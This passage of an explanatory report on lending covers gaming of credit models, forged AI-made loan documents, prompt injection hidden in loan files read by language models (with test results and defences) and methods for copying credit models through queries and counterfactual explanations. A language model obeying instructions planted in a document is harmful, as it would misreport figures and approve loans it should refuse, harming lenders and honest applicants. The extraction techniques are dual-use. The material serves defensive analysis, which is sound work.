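Retraining can also undo a robust rule. Suppose the invented bank adopts the weights of €30 for deposits and €50 for the salary record, then fits an ordinary regression to the behaviour that follows. Gamers now inflate their deposits less, so deposits look more informative than their weight implies. The regression raises the deposit weight to €37.50 and lowers the salary weight to €46.25. If the bank adopts these weights, gaming increases again and the typical error rises from €23 to €26.

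Frankel and Kartik study this temptation in *Improving Information*. They distinguish a designer who can commit to a rule, such as a government allocating aid, from a competitive market that settles on the rule that best fits current behaviour. They count credit scores in lending as a market case. A bank that deliberately gives deposits less weight could lose good customers to a rival that doesn't.

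### When the lender moves first

The Kenyan method builds on the theory of strategic classification. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) describes a game between a "Jury", here the lender, and a "Contestant", here the applicant. The lender announces a rule, and the applicant changes her features if she gains more than she loses by doing so. The lender wants to classify her correctly according to her original features, so it has to anticipate her response when choosing the rule.

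Suppose the invented bank scores applicants from 0 to 100 and wants to lend to everyone whose honest score is at least 50. The loan is worth €300 more to an applicant than her next best offer. Raising her score by one point costs her €30 and has no effect on whether she will repay, so she will buy up to ten points. If the bank announces a threshold of 50, everyone with an honest score of at least 40 can get a loan. If it announces 60, only those with honest scores of at least 50 find it worthwhile to reach the threshold, and every decision is correct.

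Hardt and colleagues give efficient methods for finding nearly optimal rules under a class of costs that includes a fixed cost per point. The problem is intractable with arbitrary costs. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that no efficient method can always find even a rule that is better than its close alternatives, unless a widely held conjecture about computation is false.

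The threshold of 60 is perfectly accurate but expensive for good applicants. Anyone with an honest score between 50 and 60 has to pay to raise it to 60 to get a loan she already deserved. If 10,000 applicants a year are spread evenly over that range, they spend an average of €150 each, or €1.5 million in total, on changes that don't make them more likely to repay.

Milli and colleagues examined this problem in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2018). *Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2021) describes their subject as the social burden that comes from optimising for accuracy. In the example, accuracy conflicts with keeping that burden low because the bank keeps out bad risks by making it too hard for them to qualify, and applicants who are only just good risks have to make nearly the same effort.

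The burden is also uneven. According to *Strategic Classification Made Practical*, Hu and colleagues showed that a rule can make it unfairly more expensive for some people to change their features than for others. If a point costs some applicants €60, perhaps because they have no second account or no time, they will buy at most five points. The bank then refuses those with honest scores between 50 and 55, although they are as likely to repay as applicants it approved.

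### Gaming and improvement

Some changes, called improvement, make an applicant more likely to repay. Suppose the applicant with an income of €3,000 and repayments of €900 a month uses her savings to clear a car loan that costs her €150 a month. Her debt ratio falls from 0.30 to 0.25, and she can afford a new loan more easily. If she instead clears the car loan with money borrowed from her brother, her recorded ratio falls by the same amount, but she still owes the money. This is gaming, because it improves her score without making her more likely to repay.

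The Kenyan experiment could not produce improvement of this kind, because making more calls did not change a participant's income or intelligence. Every response therefore counted as gaming. In lending, improvement and gaming are often hard to tell apart. Björkegren and colleagues cite a survey in Kenya and Tanzania in which respondents listed the hope of larger digital loans among their top five reasons for saving in mobile money accounts. Those savings could be a reserve against a bad month, or money that the customer withdraws once the loan arrives.

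A bank can use later repayments to distinguish improvement from gaming. If customers who reduced their debt ratio default as rarely as those who always had a low one, most of the change was probably improvement. If they default as often as before, it was probably gaming. The bank should be reluctant to reduce the weight on a feature when most changes to it reflect real improvement, because that also reduces customers' reward for paying off debts.

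Gaming can help the bank if reliable borrowers find it easier than unreliable ones do. Björkegren and colleagues show in a simulation that the bank then learns something about people from how they respond, and the best rule puts more weight on the behaviour they change.

### Does secrecy help?

In Nairobi, hiding the rule made gaming much less effective. When participants could see how the algorithm worked, 75% of the estimated changes in behaviour went in the direction the rule rewarded. When they had to guess, only 39% did. Even the robust rule had a lower error when hidden, at $3.71 compared with $4.13. Secrecy should further deter cautious people, who may not want to put effort into a change that might not count.

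However, the experiment tested secrecy under favourable conditions. Each challenge lasted a week, and nobody who had seen the published rule for a target later faced a hidden rule for the same target. The fraudster with 30 SIM cards needed only several months, and bank customers can share what they learn for years. A broker also sees hundreds of decisions.

A check in the appendix also casts doubt on the benefit of secrecy. Björkegren and colleagues repeated the comparison using only participants whom they had never paid to change the behaviours in the rule. In this group, errors were larger when the rule was hidden than when it was disclosed, at $5.12 against $4.68 for the standard rule and $4.41 against $4.11 for the robust one. Excluding 189 of the 1,344 hidden-rule observations can raise the standard rule's error to $5.12 only if a few small groups count heavily in the average, so these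 figures are weak evidence against secrecy.

Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, argue that secrecy can hurt the lender too. They study applicants who try to learn a hidden rule and then use what they have learned to game it. They define the price of opacity as the error of a hidden robust rule minus the error of a published one. They prove a condition under which this price is positive, which means the lender should publish its rule. In the full Kenyan sample, the equivalent difference was minus 42 cents.

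With a threshold of 60, the price can become positive. Suppose the bank hides the threshold. An applicant with an honest score of 54 who believes it is 50 buys no points, and the bank refuses her. If she believes it is 65, she would need 11 points at a cost of €330, which is more than the loan is worth to her, so she gives up and the bank loses her as well.

A hidden threshold of 50 avoids this, but only while few people know it. Suppose there are also 10,000 applicants with honest scores between 40 and 50, and that a tenth of all applicants know the threshold while the rest don't try to raise their scores. With a threshold of 50, the bank approves 1,000 people it should refuse, whereas with a threshold of 60 it refuses 9,000 people it should approve. Secrecy therefore works best with a rule that makes little allowance for gaming, but such a rule also does the most damage when it leaks.

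A bank can publish some of its scoring criteria and withhold others. The German credit bureau SCHUFA has published its criteria. If the invented bank tells customers that clearing card debt raises their score, many will become safer borrowers, and the credit bureau can confirm most of the change. But if it reveals which loan purposes score best, applicants can simply tick a different box.

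## Forged documents and hidden instructions in loan files read by AI

An applicant can forge a payslip to claim a higher income without changing her behaviour. Some lenders now use a language model, a program that takes in text and writes text in reply, to read applicants' documents. It can copy figures from payslips and bank statements into the credit model, summarise a company's accounts for a loan officer, or recommend a decision.

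A forged document can feed a false value into a sound credit model. A document can also contain text that the language model reading it treats as an instruction, an attack called prompt injection.

### Where lenders use language models

The research firm Celent surveyed 106 US consumer lenders in September 2025 and found that two-thirds had generative AI, such as language models, in production or development. Zest AI, which sells AI to lenders, hosts the report. *MortarBench* (2026), a test of AI assistants for mortgage underwriters, reports that lenders have recently begun using language-model agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on their own. General-purpose models answered its questions about applicants' bank statements and finances with low accuracy.

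The European Central Bank (ECB) said in a February 2026 speech that over 85% of large supervised banks use AI in some form. People still make most credit decisions. In November 2025, the ECB found that AI credit-scoring models support human decisions, though banks sometimes automate small retail loans. Its evidence came from workshops with 13 banks, according to the law firm Linklaters in *EU authorities weigh up impact of AI regulation on financial services*. These figures don't measure the much narrower category of lenders that let a language model recommend a decision.

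Voboril (2026), in *LLM-Based Policy Compliance Verification of Loan Applications*, describes a prototype at Erste Bank in Austria that checks corporate loan files against the bank's lending policy. The language model turned 90 paragraphs of policy into 36 rules, then checked 11 real files against each rule. It caught 11 of the 13 policy exceptions that staff already knew about and some they had missed. It also marked 106 checks as other than compliant, almost ten per file, and some of those results were wrong. Voboril concludes that the system can support a reviewer but cannot replace one. Bank staff write most of these files, so an outsider has less chance to plant text in them than in a payslip or bank statement.

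### A false value in a sound model

The invented bank's applicant earns €3,000 a month, and the bank refuses her loan because the credit model estimates an 11% probability of default. If she forges a payslip for €3,400, the bank approves a loan it should refuse, even if the language model reads the payslip correctly and the credit model scores the application correctly. Adversarial training cannot prevent this, because the credit model receives the same input as it would for someone who really earns €3,400.

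Forging loan documents used to take some skill because related numbers have to match. A March payslip with a monthly income of €3,400 should normally show €10,200 earned since January. If a forger raises the monthly figure from €3,000 but leaves the old total of €9,000, simple software can catch the mismatch. AI tools make it easier to change every related number. The head of AUSTRAC, Australia's financial intelligence agency, warned in *CEO speech AFIA Risk Summit* that these tools can produce payslips, bank statements and employment histories within minutes.

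The largest reported case is also Australian. Commonwealth Bank reportedly suspects that borrowers fraudulently obtained about A$1 billion in home loans, partly with AI-generated documents (Walsh, 2026, *Why Commonwealth Bank's $1 billion suspected loan fraud should change how we bank*). The bank blamed attempts through brokers and referral channels, according to MPA's *Commonwealth Bank uncovers $1bn in suspected home loan fraud*. Neither account gives the share of the suspected fraud that involved AI.

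AUSTRAC's *Fintel Alliance uncovers coordinated mortgage fraud across major lenders* describes a joint analysis of data from ten Australian banks that found potentially hundreds of millions of dollars in suspect loans. Warning signs included inflated incomes and falsified documents, but the publication does not separate AI-made documents from other forgeries either. Its total for the ten banks is lower than the one reported for Commonwealth Bank alone, so the two investigations probably counted different things.

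Estimates of AI's share differ by a factor of more than a hundred. In a survey of 1,018 Australian borrowers, 18% said they had used AI to create or alter loan documents, Information Age reported in *1 in 5 borrowers use AI to fake mortgage documents* (2026). Despite the headline, the survey did not separate false documents from truthful ones, so it could have counted someone who used a chatbot to tidy up a letter from her employer.

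The only running count comes from Inscribe, which sells fraud detection. Its *Annual Report* puts AI-generated documents at just over 0.1% of those it has processed each month since April 2026, with forgeries made from templates two to three times as common. The figure is based on flagged documents, which may include false alarms. It leaves out genuine documents edited with AI, which Inscribe says it cannot yet measure in aggregate. If the invented bank received three documents with each of its 200,000 applications, a rate of 0.1% would mean 600 AI-generated documents a year.

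### What experienced reviewers noticed

Edited documents are difficult for people to detect too. Ren, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Loan Processors and Underwriters Spot AI-Edited Statements?*, took 47 genuine bank statements, payslips, tax forms and similar documents from one consenting person. AI agents replaced the name, address and identifying numbers to create three fictitious applicants, but did not change any amounts or dates. Three people with experience in underwriting or loan processing each reviewed one applicant's documents without knowing they were forged.

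Only 14 (10.6%) of the reviewers' 132 judgements cited real evidence of the forgery. All 14 relied on numbers that should have matched, such as an account number that differed between two parts of a statement. Reviewers noticed the contradiction in 9 of the 23 cases where a document contradicted itself, but in only 5 of the 78 where it contradicted only another document in the package. They also complained about cropped text and odd backgrounds, but the genuine statements had these too.

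The study probably makes reviewers look worse than they would be at a bank. They earned $25 or $30 for a task advertised as taking one to three hours, or at most about four minutes per document, and they had only the documents to work from. But the researchers knowingly left in the mismatches, which a careful forger would remove. The study included no genuine packages, so it cannot show how often such reviewers would suspect an honest applicant. The researchers also work for a company that sells forgery detection.

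### Why a document can give orders

A credit model's income field holds a number, so an applicant cannot use it to tell the model anything else. A language model has no such separation. *Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses* (2023) describes its input as a single text, made by joining an instruction to some data. If s is the bank's instruction, x the applicant's document and f the language model, the reply is

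f(s + x),

where the plus sign means that one text follows the other. The bank may put labels around the document and tell the model to ignore any instructions inside it. Training can also make the model more likely to obey the bank. But these measures only influence how the model interprets the text. Nothing in the input format stops it from treating a sentence in x as part of s.

*Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (2025) illustrates prompt injection with a job candidate's CV. The employer writes the instruction, which is trusted, and the candidate supplies the data, which is not. The candidate can add instructions to the CV in white text on a white page, so that a human reader never sees them. Someone might hide similar text in a loan file to change the income the model reports, its summary or its recommendation.

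### Tests on loan files and similar paperwork

Arslan (2026), in *Janus*, tested a language model on 50 invented consumer loan applications. Twenty were ordinary, 12 asked for more than the lender's €5,000 limit, 10 contained injected instructions and 8 were malformed. The model extracted the details of each application, then reread the original text and recommended whether to approve the loan. A separate program with a fixed rule could refuse any payment above the limit. Arslan ran the test three times, with different information in the recommendation prompt each time.

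| What the prompt included | Ordinary applications approved, of 20 | Loans over the limit approved by the model | Paid without the fixed rule | Paid with the fixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The limit, and that amounts were in cents | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Neither | 6 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Only that amounts were in cents | 18 | 6 | 6 | 0 |

When the prompt stated the limit, the model recommended refusing all ten applications with injected instructions. When the prompt gave the unit but not the limit, the model approved six loans that were too large. Three of those applications contained injected instructions and three did not, so in this test ordinary misjudgements led to as many bad approvals as the attacks did. The fixed rule stopped all six loans.

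But the rule could check only the amount the model extracted. In the run with the full prompt, two of the ten injections made the model record a request for €4,000 when Arslan had labelled the applications as €40,000 and €60,000. The €60,000 label is debatable, because that application stated both amounts. The model then recommended refusing both applications, although in one case it did not detect the wrong amount. When Arslan replaced the recommendations with automatic approval, the fixed rule allowed both €4,000 payments.

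Arslan ran a small test on one model, using applications he wrote himself. Six approvals exceeded the limit, and his 95% confidence interval for the true rate of such approvals runs from 12% to 54%. The test is good evidence that a fixed rule limits the damage, but it doesn't reliably show how often injection works.

An injection's success can depend heavily on the model and the type of text added. In *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models* (2026), language models ranked job candidates, one of whom had added text to their résumé. The table gives the attack's success rate for text that describes the candidate and text that instructs the model.

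| Candidate who added the text | Type of text | DeepSeek-V3.2 | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of several equally good candidates | Descriptive | 86.2% | 7.4% |
| One of several equally good candidates | Instructive | 85.4% | 59.7% |
| A weak candidate in a mixed group | Descriptive | 41.0% | 6.8% |
| A weak candidate in a mixed group | Instructive | 93.2% | 45.6% |

With DeepSeek-V3.2, instructions moved weak candidates up by an average of 6.5 places. A bank should not apply these figures to its own system, because a ranking is easier to manipulate than a loan decision with a fixed limit, and newer models may resist better. But the figures show that a bank has to repeat its tests whenever it changes the language model. Specialised training does not guarantee resistance either. *Mortgage Language Model* (2025), which presents a model trained for the mortgage industry, reports 66.4%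 resistance to prompt injection in the developers' own tests.

All these figures come from experiments. The Australian cases involve forged documents, and researchers have apparently not documented a hidden instruction in a real lender's files.

### Taking income from its source

The best protection against a forged payslip is to stop relying on the applicant's copy. With her permission, the bank can get her income from her employer's payroll provider or from the bank that receives her salary. The credit model then receives her actual income of €3,000 instead of the forged €3,400. A hidden instruction in the payslip also has no effect if no language model reads the payslip.

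Tax records are another source. Broker Daily's *Banking associations back ATO data sharing after AUSTRAC fraud probe* reports that Australian banking associations want access to the tax office's income data. These records cover many self-employed people who have no payroll provider, but they can be more than a year old, and someone who started a business this spring has no tax return to share.

Genuine bank records can still be misleading. AUSTRAC found borrowers who made repayments with offshore or third-party funds, and businesses whose activity was fabricated or impossible to verify. If a fraud ring's shell company pays a member €3,400 every month, his bank will accurately confirm the deposits, so the lender still has to check that the employer exists.

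The harm to honest applicants depends on how the bank calculates income. Suppose a self-employed gardener makes €36,000 a year, but only €1,800 a month from December to February. If he applies in March and the bank averages his last three months, his income appears to be €1,800 a month instead of €3,000. With repayments of €900 a month, his debt ratio rises from 0.30 to 0.50, and the bank will probably refuse him. Averaging over 12 months would solve this, but it requires him to share a year of transactions, which may reveal his medical bills or religious donations.

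People without online accounts, and people paid in cash, may have nothing to connect. The bank can limit the problem by asking for source data only for the 15,000 approvals that depend on income. If 10% of those applicants cannot connect an account, 1,500 people a year need another route, such as a branch appointment with original documents. Otherwise, the bank would exclude honest applicants because of how they bank. At 30 minutes each, the appointments would take 750 hours of staff time a year.

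### Limiting what the language model can do

Where the bank still has to read documents, it can restrict the language model's output to fixed fields, such as a monthly income, a date and a type of employment from a short list, and use ordinary software to reject anything else. The model then has no field in which to praise the applicant or approve the loan, even if a document instructs it to. Arslan's test showed that an instruction can still change a number, so the bank should compare each extracted value with the application form and the other documents.

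Fixed fields also discard explanations. A shop owner's accounts may show a poor year with a note that she closed for three months of building work, but a field for annual profit records only the poor year. The bank could let her request a review by a loan officer, though this would slow the decision.

The language model should also have no power to approve a loan. It can supply the income figure, while the credit model and the bank's fixed rules produce the decision. The rule took only three lines of code in Arslan's test, so it is easy to add. The bigger drawback is that applicants who deserve an exception have to wait for a person to review their case. That person should see the original document, because a loan officer who reads only the language model's summary could repeat whatever a hidden instruction put there.

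Another option is to clean the document before the model reads it. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) proposes converting grant applications to a standard form and scoring them for signs of injection. *PhantomLint* (2025) describes a tool that looks for instructions hidden from human readers. But some hidden text is innocent, such as the invisible layer many scanners add to make pages searchable, and a crude filter would flag applicants who scan paper payslips. Zeng and colleagues note that researchers have tested many defences for financial AI only on simplified benchmarks.

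### Sending mismatches to a person

Software should compare the documents, since the reviewers in the forgery study missed most of the mismatches. A person can then find out why two documents don't match. Ren and colleagues point out that honest applicants may have several accounts, a new address or statements that mask different digits of the same account number.

Suppose 1,000 of the invented bank's 200,000 applications contain forged documents, and the software flags 80% of those and 3% of the honest ones. Staff would receive 800 forged files and 5,970 honest ones, so 88% of the applicants they investigated would have done nothing wrong. At 20 minutes per file, reviewing them all would take about 2,260 hours a year.

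Automatic refusal would turn away more than seven honest applicants for every forger. Staff should instead ask the applicant for an explanation and confirm the disputed value with the employer or bank that issued the document, since looking at the document again is unlikely to show whether it was forged.

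## Model theft: copying a credit model through its answers

A fraud ring can learn which applications a bank would approve by copying the bank's credit model. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) showed in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* that copying a model can take little effort. They copied models hosted by Amazon and BigML, which trained models for customers and answered queries over the internet.

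One target was a decision tree for German Credit, a public set of 1,000 loan records. The researchers set up the tree in one BigML account and attacked it from another. After 1,150 queries and 631 seconds, they had a copy that agreed with the original on every input they tested. At BigML's minimum fees, the queries would have cost between about 12 cents and $6.

The experiment is ten years old, and the services made theft unusually easy by returning scores with many decimal places and accepting queries with some features left blank. A bank has no reason to do either for the public. But Tramèr and colleagues pointed out that the number of queries needed doesn't depend on how much data the owner used to train the model. If the invented bank trains a logistic regression on 300,000 loans, a thief needs no more queries than if it had used 3,000.

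### Twenty-one equations

Logistic regression is the easiest model to copy. It obeys the equation

ln(p / (1 − p)) = w·x + b,

where p is the estimated probability of default, x the list of features, w the list of their weights and b a constant. Each query with an exact score gives the thief one equation in which only w and b are unknown. The invented bank's model has 20 weights and one constant, so 21 independent queries reveal all of it.

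Suppose the thief changes only the loan term, from 48 to 60 months, and the score rises from 11% to 12%. The left side of the equation rises from −2.09 to −1.99, so each extra month has a weight of about 0.008. Tramèr and colleagues used this method on logistic models with two possible outcomes. They needed 41 queries on average and 113 at most, and the copies' predictions matched the originals' in all their tests.

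Domain constraints are only a small obstacle. A thief can't change income without changing the debt ratio, but a few different combinations of income and repayments are enough to separate their weights. If one feature were always the sum of two others, the thief could not separate the three weights, but the copy could still match the original on real applications because the same relationship would hold in all of them.

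If the bank answers only "approve" or "refuse", the thief has to find the boundary between the two answers. She takes one refused and one approved application, submits one halfway between them, and keeps the half that contains the boundary. Ten halvings narrow a €10,000 range of income to about €10. With 20 features, 20 suitable boundary points determine the whole boundary, so she needs about 200 queries. Her copy reproduces the bank's decisions but not its probabilities.

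The figure of 200 is idealized because it ignores the queries needed to find starting points and how small errors add up. In the experiments by Tramèr and colleagues, this kind of boundary search took about 2,050 queries on average for models that had needed only 41 when scores were available. A better method trains a provisional copy, queries the cases where the copy's predictions are least certain, and retrains. It reached over 99% agreement with 827 queries. If queries scale in proportion to the number of unknowns, a model with 21 unknowns would take roughly 1,050 queries by the first method and 420 by the second.

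A bank can undo much of this protection if its eligibility checker tells applicants how much they could borrow. An answer such as "you could borrow up to €8,700" gives the thief a point on the model's decision boundary, so the thief again needs about 20 queries.

### Trees, ensembles and surrogates

A decision tree sorts applications into groups, called leaves, and gives everyone in a leaf the same answer. If that answer is a precise score, it almost uniquely identifies the leaf. Suppose a thief raises the income on an application step by step, and the score stays at exactly 0.7312 until income reaches €3,250, when it changes to 0.4108. The tree must split on income at that point. The thief can map each leaf by repeating this for every feature, and then move on to its neighbours.

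The German Credit tree had only 26 leaves. Copying a tree with 318 leaves took 29,609 queries. Rounding the scores to three or four decimal places severely weakened the attack on most of the classification trees, because more leaves then shared the same score.

Many lenders combine hundreds of trees in a random forest, like BGL's, or a boosted ensemble, where each tree corrects the errors of those before it. The combined score changes whenever an input crosses a split in any tree, so a thief can't easily tell which tree caused the change. Tramèr and colleagues suspected that ensembles would be harder to copy than single trees, but did not test them.

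A thief who can't reconstruct the model exactly can train a surrogate, a model that imitates it. She collects realistic applications, for example from public loan records, and submits them as queries. She then trains the surrogate with the bank's answers as labels. She tests it on queries she left out of training and measures agreement, the share on which the surrogate and the bank's model make the same decision.

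This works for any type of model but can take many more queries. For small neural networks, Tramèr and colleagues reached over 99.9% agreement with an average of 5,410 queries when they had scores. Without scores, they needed 108,200 to reach 99.2%. Some newer methods generate their own queries instead of using real records. According to *TabKD* (2026), those that work well on images may fail on tree ensembles, partly because an ensemble's output changes in jumps.

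Keeping the model's type secret helps only a little. Khouna, Ferry and Vidal (2025) found in *From Counterfactuals to Trees* that surrogates copied decision trees and forests better when they were of the same type as the original, but that knowing the original's exact settings gave no further advantage.

### What an explanation gives away

The invented bank tells its refused applicant that she would have got the loan with an income of €3,400. This counterfactual explanation describes an application just on the approved side of the boundary, so a thief who has it can skip most of a ten-step search.

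It can also show which features matter. For a linear model such as logistic regression, the shortest route to approval runs at a right angle to the boundary, and the change in each feature is proportional to its weight. Wang, Qian and Miao (2022), in *DualCF*, used this to prove that two explanations can be enough. The thief submits an application and receives a counterfactual c. She then submits c itself and receives a second counterfactual, c′, back on the original side. Both lie at the same distance from the boundary, so

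- the midpoint, (c + c′) / 2, is on the boundary;
- the difference, c − c′, gives the relative weights of all the features.

This requires an explanation that changes every feature a little, whereas a bank would more likely name one or two changes. *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* (2026) includes a proof for explanations that always point in the same direction. One query finds the direction, and one more per feature recovers the model exactly. For the invented bank, that is again 21 queries.

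To copy a credit model with a curved decision boundary, an attacker has to train a surrogate model. In *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations*, Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs (2020) trained one on both the queries and their counterfactuals. Their target was a neural network that predicted which of about 30,000 Taiwanese credit card users would default.

The method has a weakness when the bank explains only refusals. Suppose the bank refuses an application with an income of €3,000 and returns a counterfactual of €3,400. Ordinary training tends to put the copy's boundary midway, at about €3,200, although the true one is next to €3,400, so the copy approves people the bank would refuse. Wang and colleagues avoid this by training on pairs like c and c′, but an attacker can get such pairs only if the bank tells approved applicants how they could have been refused.

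*Model Reconstruction Using Counterfactual Explanations* (Dissanayake and Dutta, 2024) shows how to copy a model using only explanations of refusals. The copy is trained to put each counterfactual at or above the boundary, with no penalty if it lies further inside the approved region. The table compares this attack with the older one by Aïvodji and colleagues. HELOC is a public set of records on credit lines secured by borrowers' homes.

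| Attack | Data | Queries | Decisions explained | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aïvodji and colleagues | Taiwanese cards | 100 | All | 97% |
| Aïvodji and colleagues | Taiwanese cards | 1,000 | All | 98% |
| The same attack, run by Dissanayake and Dutta | Taiwanese cards | 400 | Refusals only | 89% |
| Dissanayake and Dutta | Taiwanese cards | 400 | Refusals only | 99% |
| The same older attack | HELOC | 400 | Refusals only | 91% |
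| Dissanayake and Dutta | HELOC | 400 | Refusals only | 96% |

The card results are less impressive than they look. For comparison, Aïvodji and colleagues trained a copy on 4,948 ordinary answers without explanations, and it agreed with the original 88.5% of the time. It predicted actual repayment correctly in 77.86% of cases, almost exactly the share of people in this data who repaid. The copy had therefore probably learned to predict repayment for everyone, which a thief can do without querying the model. So 88.5% is the baseline for judging the 97%, and the comparison shows little about what a competent thief could do without explanations.

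The HELOC results are more informative because borrowers in that data divide almost evenly into good and bad, so a copy that gave everyone the same answer would agree with the original model only about half the time. Wang and colleagues also tested their attack on HELOC and on Give Me Some Credit, another public set of loan records. Their attack had the highest agreement of the attacks compared when it used few queries, but its advantage shrank as the number of queries grew.

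The thief also needs to know what typical applicants look like. Aïvodji and colleagues tested this on census income data. With 1,000 queries, the copy agreed with the original model about 94% of the time if the thief had similar records. With random queries, agreement was only about 85%, and a copy that gave everyone the same answer would probably have reached 81%.

### Exact copies of forests, and a test of other explanations

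Khouna and colleagues used counterfactuals to copy trees and forests exactly. The attacker starts with the full range of possible applications, pictured as a box, and asks for the counterfactual nearest its centre. The feature values in the reply show where the model splits, so the attacker cuts the box there and repeats the process in each part. When a part contains no counterfactual, every application in it gets the same decision.

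The attack copied single trees with far fewer queries than the 2016 method, including on German Credit and card data. For forests, the researchers tested it only on COMPAS, a set of criminal records with five features. The theory also covers boosted ensembles, but the worst-case number of queries grows very quickly. With 20 features and one split on each, the formula gives a worst case of about 2.1 million queries.

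The attack also needs a service that finds the nearest counterfactual within any range the attacker sets for each input. *CUTPURSE* (Magara, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) says that deployed services rarely meet this assumption. A bank that gives each refused applicant one explanation doesn't meet it.

Magara and colleagues studied LIME and SHAP, two common explanation methods that rank the features behind a decision. Across six datasets and five types of model, attackers gained no systematic advantage from using the rankings to choose queries. LIME also reports the range in which each value falls, and using these ranges raised agreement between the copy and the original model by up to 41 percentage points. But by default the ranges are quartiles of the service's background data, and attackers could estimate them from similar records of their own.

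They then built an attack that uses no explanations. It spreads its queries widely, searches between approved and refused cases, and tries values from the quartiles of the attacker's own data. On models with continuous features, it beat the earlier attack by 7.0 percentage points, even when that attack had LIME's ranges. Withholding such details therefore does little to protect a model if the service returns probabilities, as it did in these experiments. The results don't cover counterfactual explanations, which reveal something about the model's own decision boundary.

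### What a thief could do at a real bank

In most of these experiments the thief could set every feature, but a loan applicant can't choose what's in her credit bureau file. Each application also adds to the count of recent applications in that file, which the invented bank's model uses as a feature, so every query alters the answer to the next. The bank retrains its model each quarter, so a thief who takes a year would combine answers from four different models.

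However, a fraudster may not need the whole model. If an applicant can change only six of the 20 features, the combined effect of the other 14 is a constant for that person. That leaves seven unknowns, so seven exact scores, or about 60 approve-or-refuse answers, would be enough to work out how to fill in that person's form. A logistic model uses the same weights for everyone, so with exact scores, each further member of a fraud ring needs only one more query to find their own constant.

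Eligibility checkers are more exposed than formal applications. If a checker asks visitors to describe their own credit history, a thief can choose the features that the bureau would otherwise supply. However, the model she copies might only be a simplified one that the bank built for the checker. A checker that retrieves the real bureau file stops her from choosing these features, but it often uses a search that other lenders can't see, so repeated checks don't damage her credit record.

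A broker may not need false applications to copy the model. Suppose he submits applications for 400 clients a year and has permission to see their bureau files. His normal business would produce as many queries as Dissanayake and Dutta used, although with quarterly retraining, only about 100 would go to each version of the model. He would also lack the features that come from the bank's own accounts.

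### Searching on the copy

A fraud ring with a copy of the model can search for adversarial applications offline, even with a method that needs up to 400,000 evaluations, like the one used on BGL's overdraft model. The copy doesn't have to be very accurate. Tramèr and colleagues describe work by Papernot and others in which copies of neural networks agreed with the originals only about 80% of the time, but inputs designed to fool the copies also fooled the originals with high probability.

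Even a copy that agrees with the bank's model on 96% of applications could be wrong about far more than 4% of those a search finds, because the search selects surprisingly low risk scores and some of those are the copy's mistakes. A careful ring would therefore choose an application that the copy scores at 5% instead of just under the bank's 10% threshold. It could also have several members apply. If each application had an independent, even chance of success, five members would have a 97% chance of getting at least one loan.

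### How far a query limit goes

Suppose the invented bank allows each person three queries a month. The table shows how many identities a thief would need to copy the model in one month, or in the quarter before the bank retrains it.

| Attack | Queries | Identities, one month | Identities, one quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic model, exact scores | 21 | 7 | 3 |
| Logistic model, decisions only, ideal case | 200 | 67 | 23 |
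| Logistic model, decisions only, scaled from experiments | 420 | 140 | 47 |
| Neural network, explained refusals | 400 | 134 | 45 |
| German Credit tree, exact scores | 1,150 | 384 | 128 |
| Search for an adversarial application without a copy | 400,000 | 133,334 | 44,445 |

The limit rules out the last attack but hardly affects the first. The attacks in between would require an organised group. The fraudster who used 30 SIM cards to study a Kenyan lender could have made 270 queries in a quarter under this limit, enough for the ideal-case attack that uses only decisions.

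These numbers hold only if the bank can tell people apart. If a new email address counts as a new person, an attacker can create 67 identities in an hour. A limit per person also fails against a broker, because 300 clients with three queries each give the broker 900 queries a month. The bank would need a second limit for each partner, based on how many real applications that partner sends.

Honest people would also reach the limit of three queries a month. Someone comparing three loan amounts over two terms needs six queries, so she has to wait a month for half of them. Someone who types €300 instead of €3,000 wastes one. An applicant whose broker has already used all three can't check for herself. If 300,000 people a year use the checker and 5% need more than three queries in a month, the limit inconveniences 15,000 of them.

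If the bank didn't count changes to the loan amount and term as new queries, a thief could find a boundary point for each invented profile by varying the amount. She would need 20 counted queries instead of 200, and seven identities instead of 67. Since people most often compare amounts and terms, a better compromise is to answer for three standard amounts at once, such as €5,000, €10,000 and €15,000. A thief would learn only about as much from this as from two halvings. Staff could also restore a query when an applicant corrects a typing error or the bureau fixes a mistake in the applicant's file.

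### Coarser answers

Withholding exact scores hinders a thief more than the limit does, and the effects of the two controls multiply. Copying a logistic model from decisions alone takes about ten times as many queries as copying it from exact scores in the ideal case, and 20 to 50 times as many in the experiments. Rounding the scores is a weaker defence. Tramèr and colleagues found that rounding to four or five decimal places had no effect on their attack on logistic models with several possible outcomes. Rounding to two or three places weakened the attack, but it still did much better than one using decisions alone.

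If the invented bank rounded its scores to whole percentages, a single measurement would be very imprecise. The true scores behind 11% and 12% could be anything that rounds to those figures, so the weight of the loan term could lie anywhere between zero and twice the estimate. A thief can reduce the error by making larger changes to the inputs and sending more queries.

If a bank sets each customer's interest rate from her estimated risk, a quote of 8.37% is nearly as useful to a thief as the hidden score itself. To reveal less, the bank could offer only a few rates, such as 8% and 11%, but someone whose risk justified 9% might then pay 11%, or about €460 more on €10,000 over four years. If the bank refuses an applicant without giving details, and she narrowly missed the threshold, she can't tell whether to save for two months or give up.

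The bank can also explain only refusals. Approved applicants lose almost nothing, but this doesn't stop Dissanayake and Dutta's attack. They also tried six ways of generating explanations for HELOC. With 200 queries, five of them still gave 95% or 96% agreement, including one that changed only features an applicant could act on. The sixth, which used a neural network to produce realistic examples, reduced agreement to 82%. The bank can also make its explanations less precise by asking for a larger change than necessary, but this isn't reliable protection, because several of the six methods already placed their explanations well inside the approved region. It would also mislead an applicant who needs €3,400 but is told €3,700.

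### Spotting a thief, and holding partners to a contract

The bank can look for systematic queries, such as a long series in which one feature changes and the rest stay fixed. Aïvodji and colleagues expect such monitoring to fail against their attack, because the attacker needs few queries, chooses them all in advance and can spread them over several accounts that look normal.

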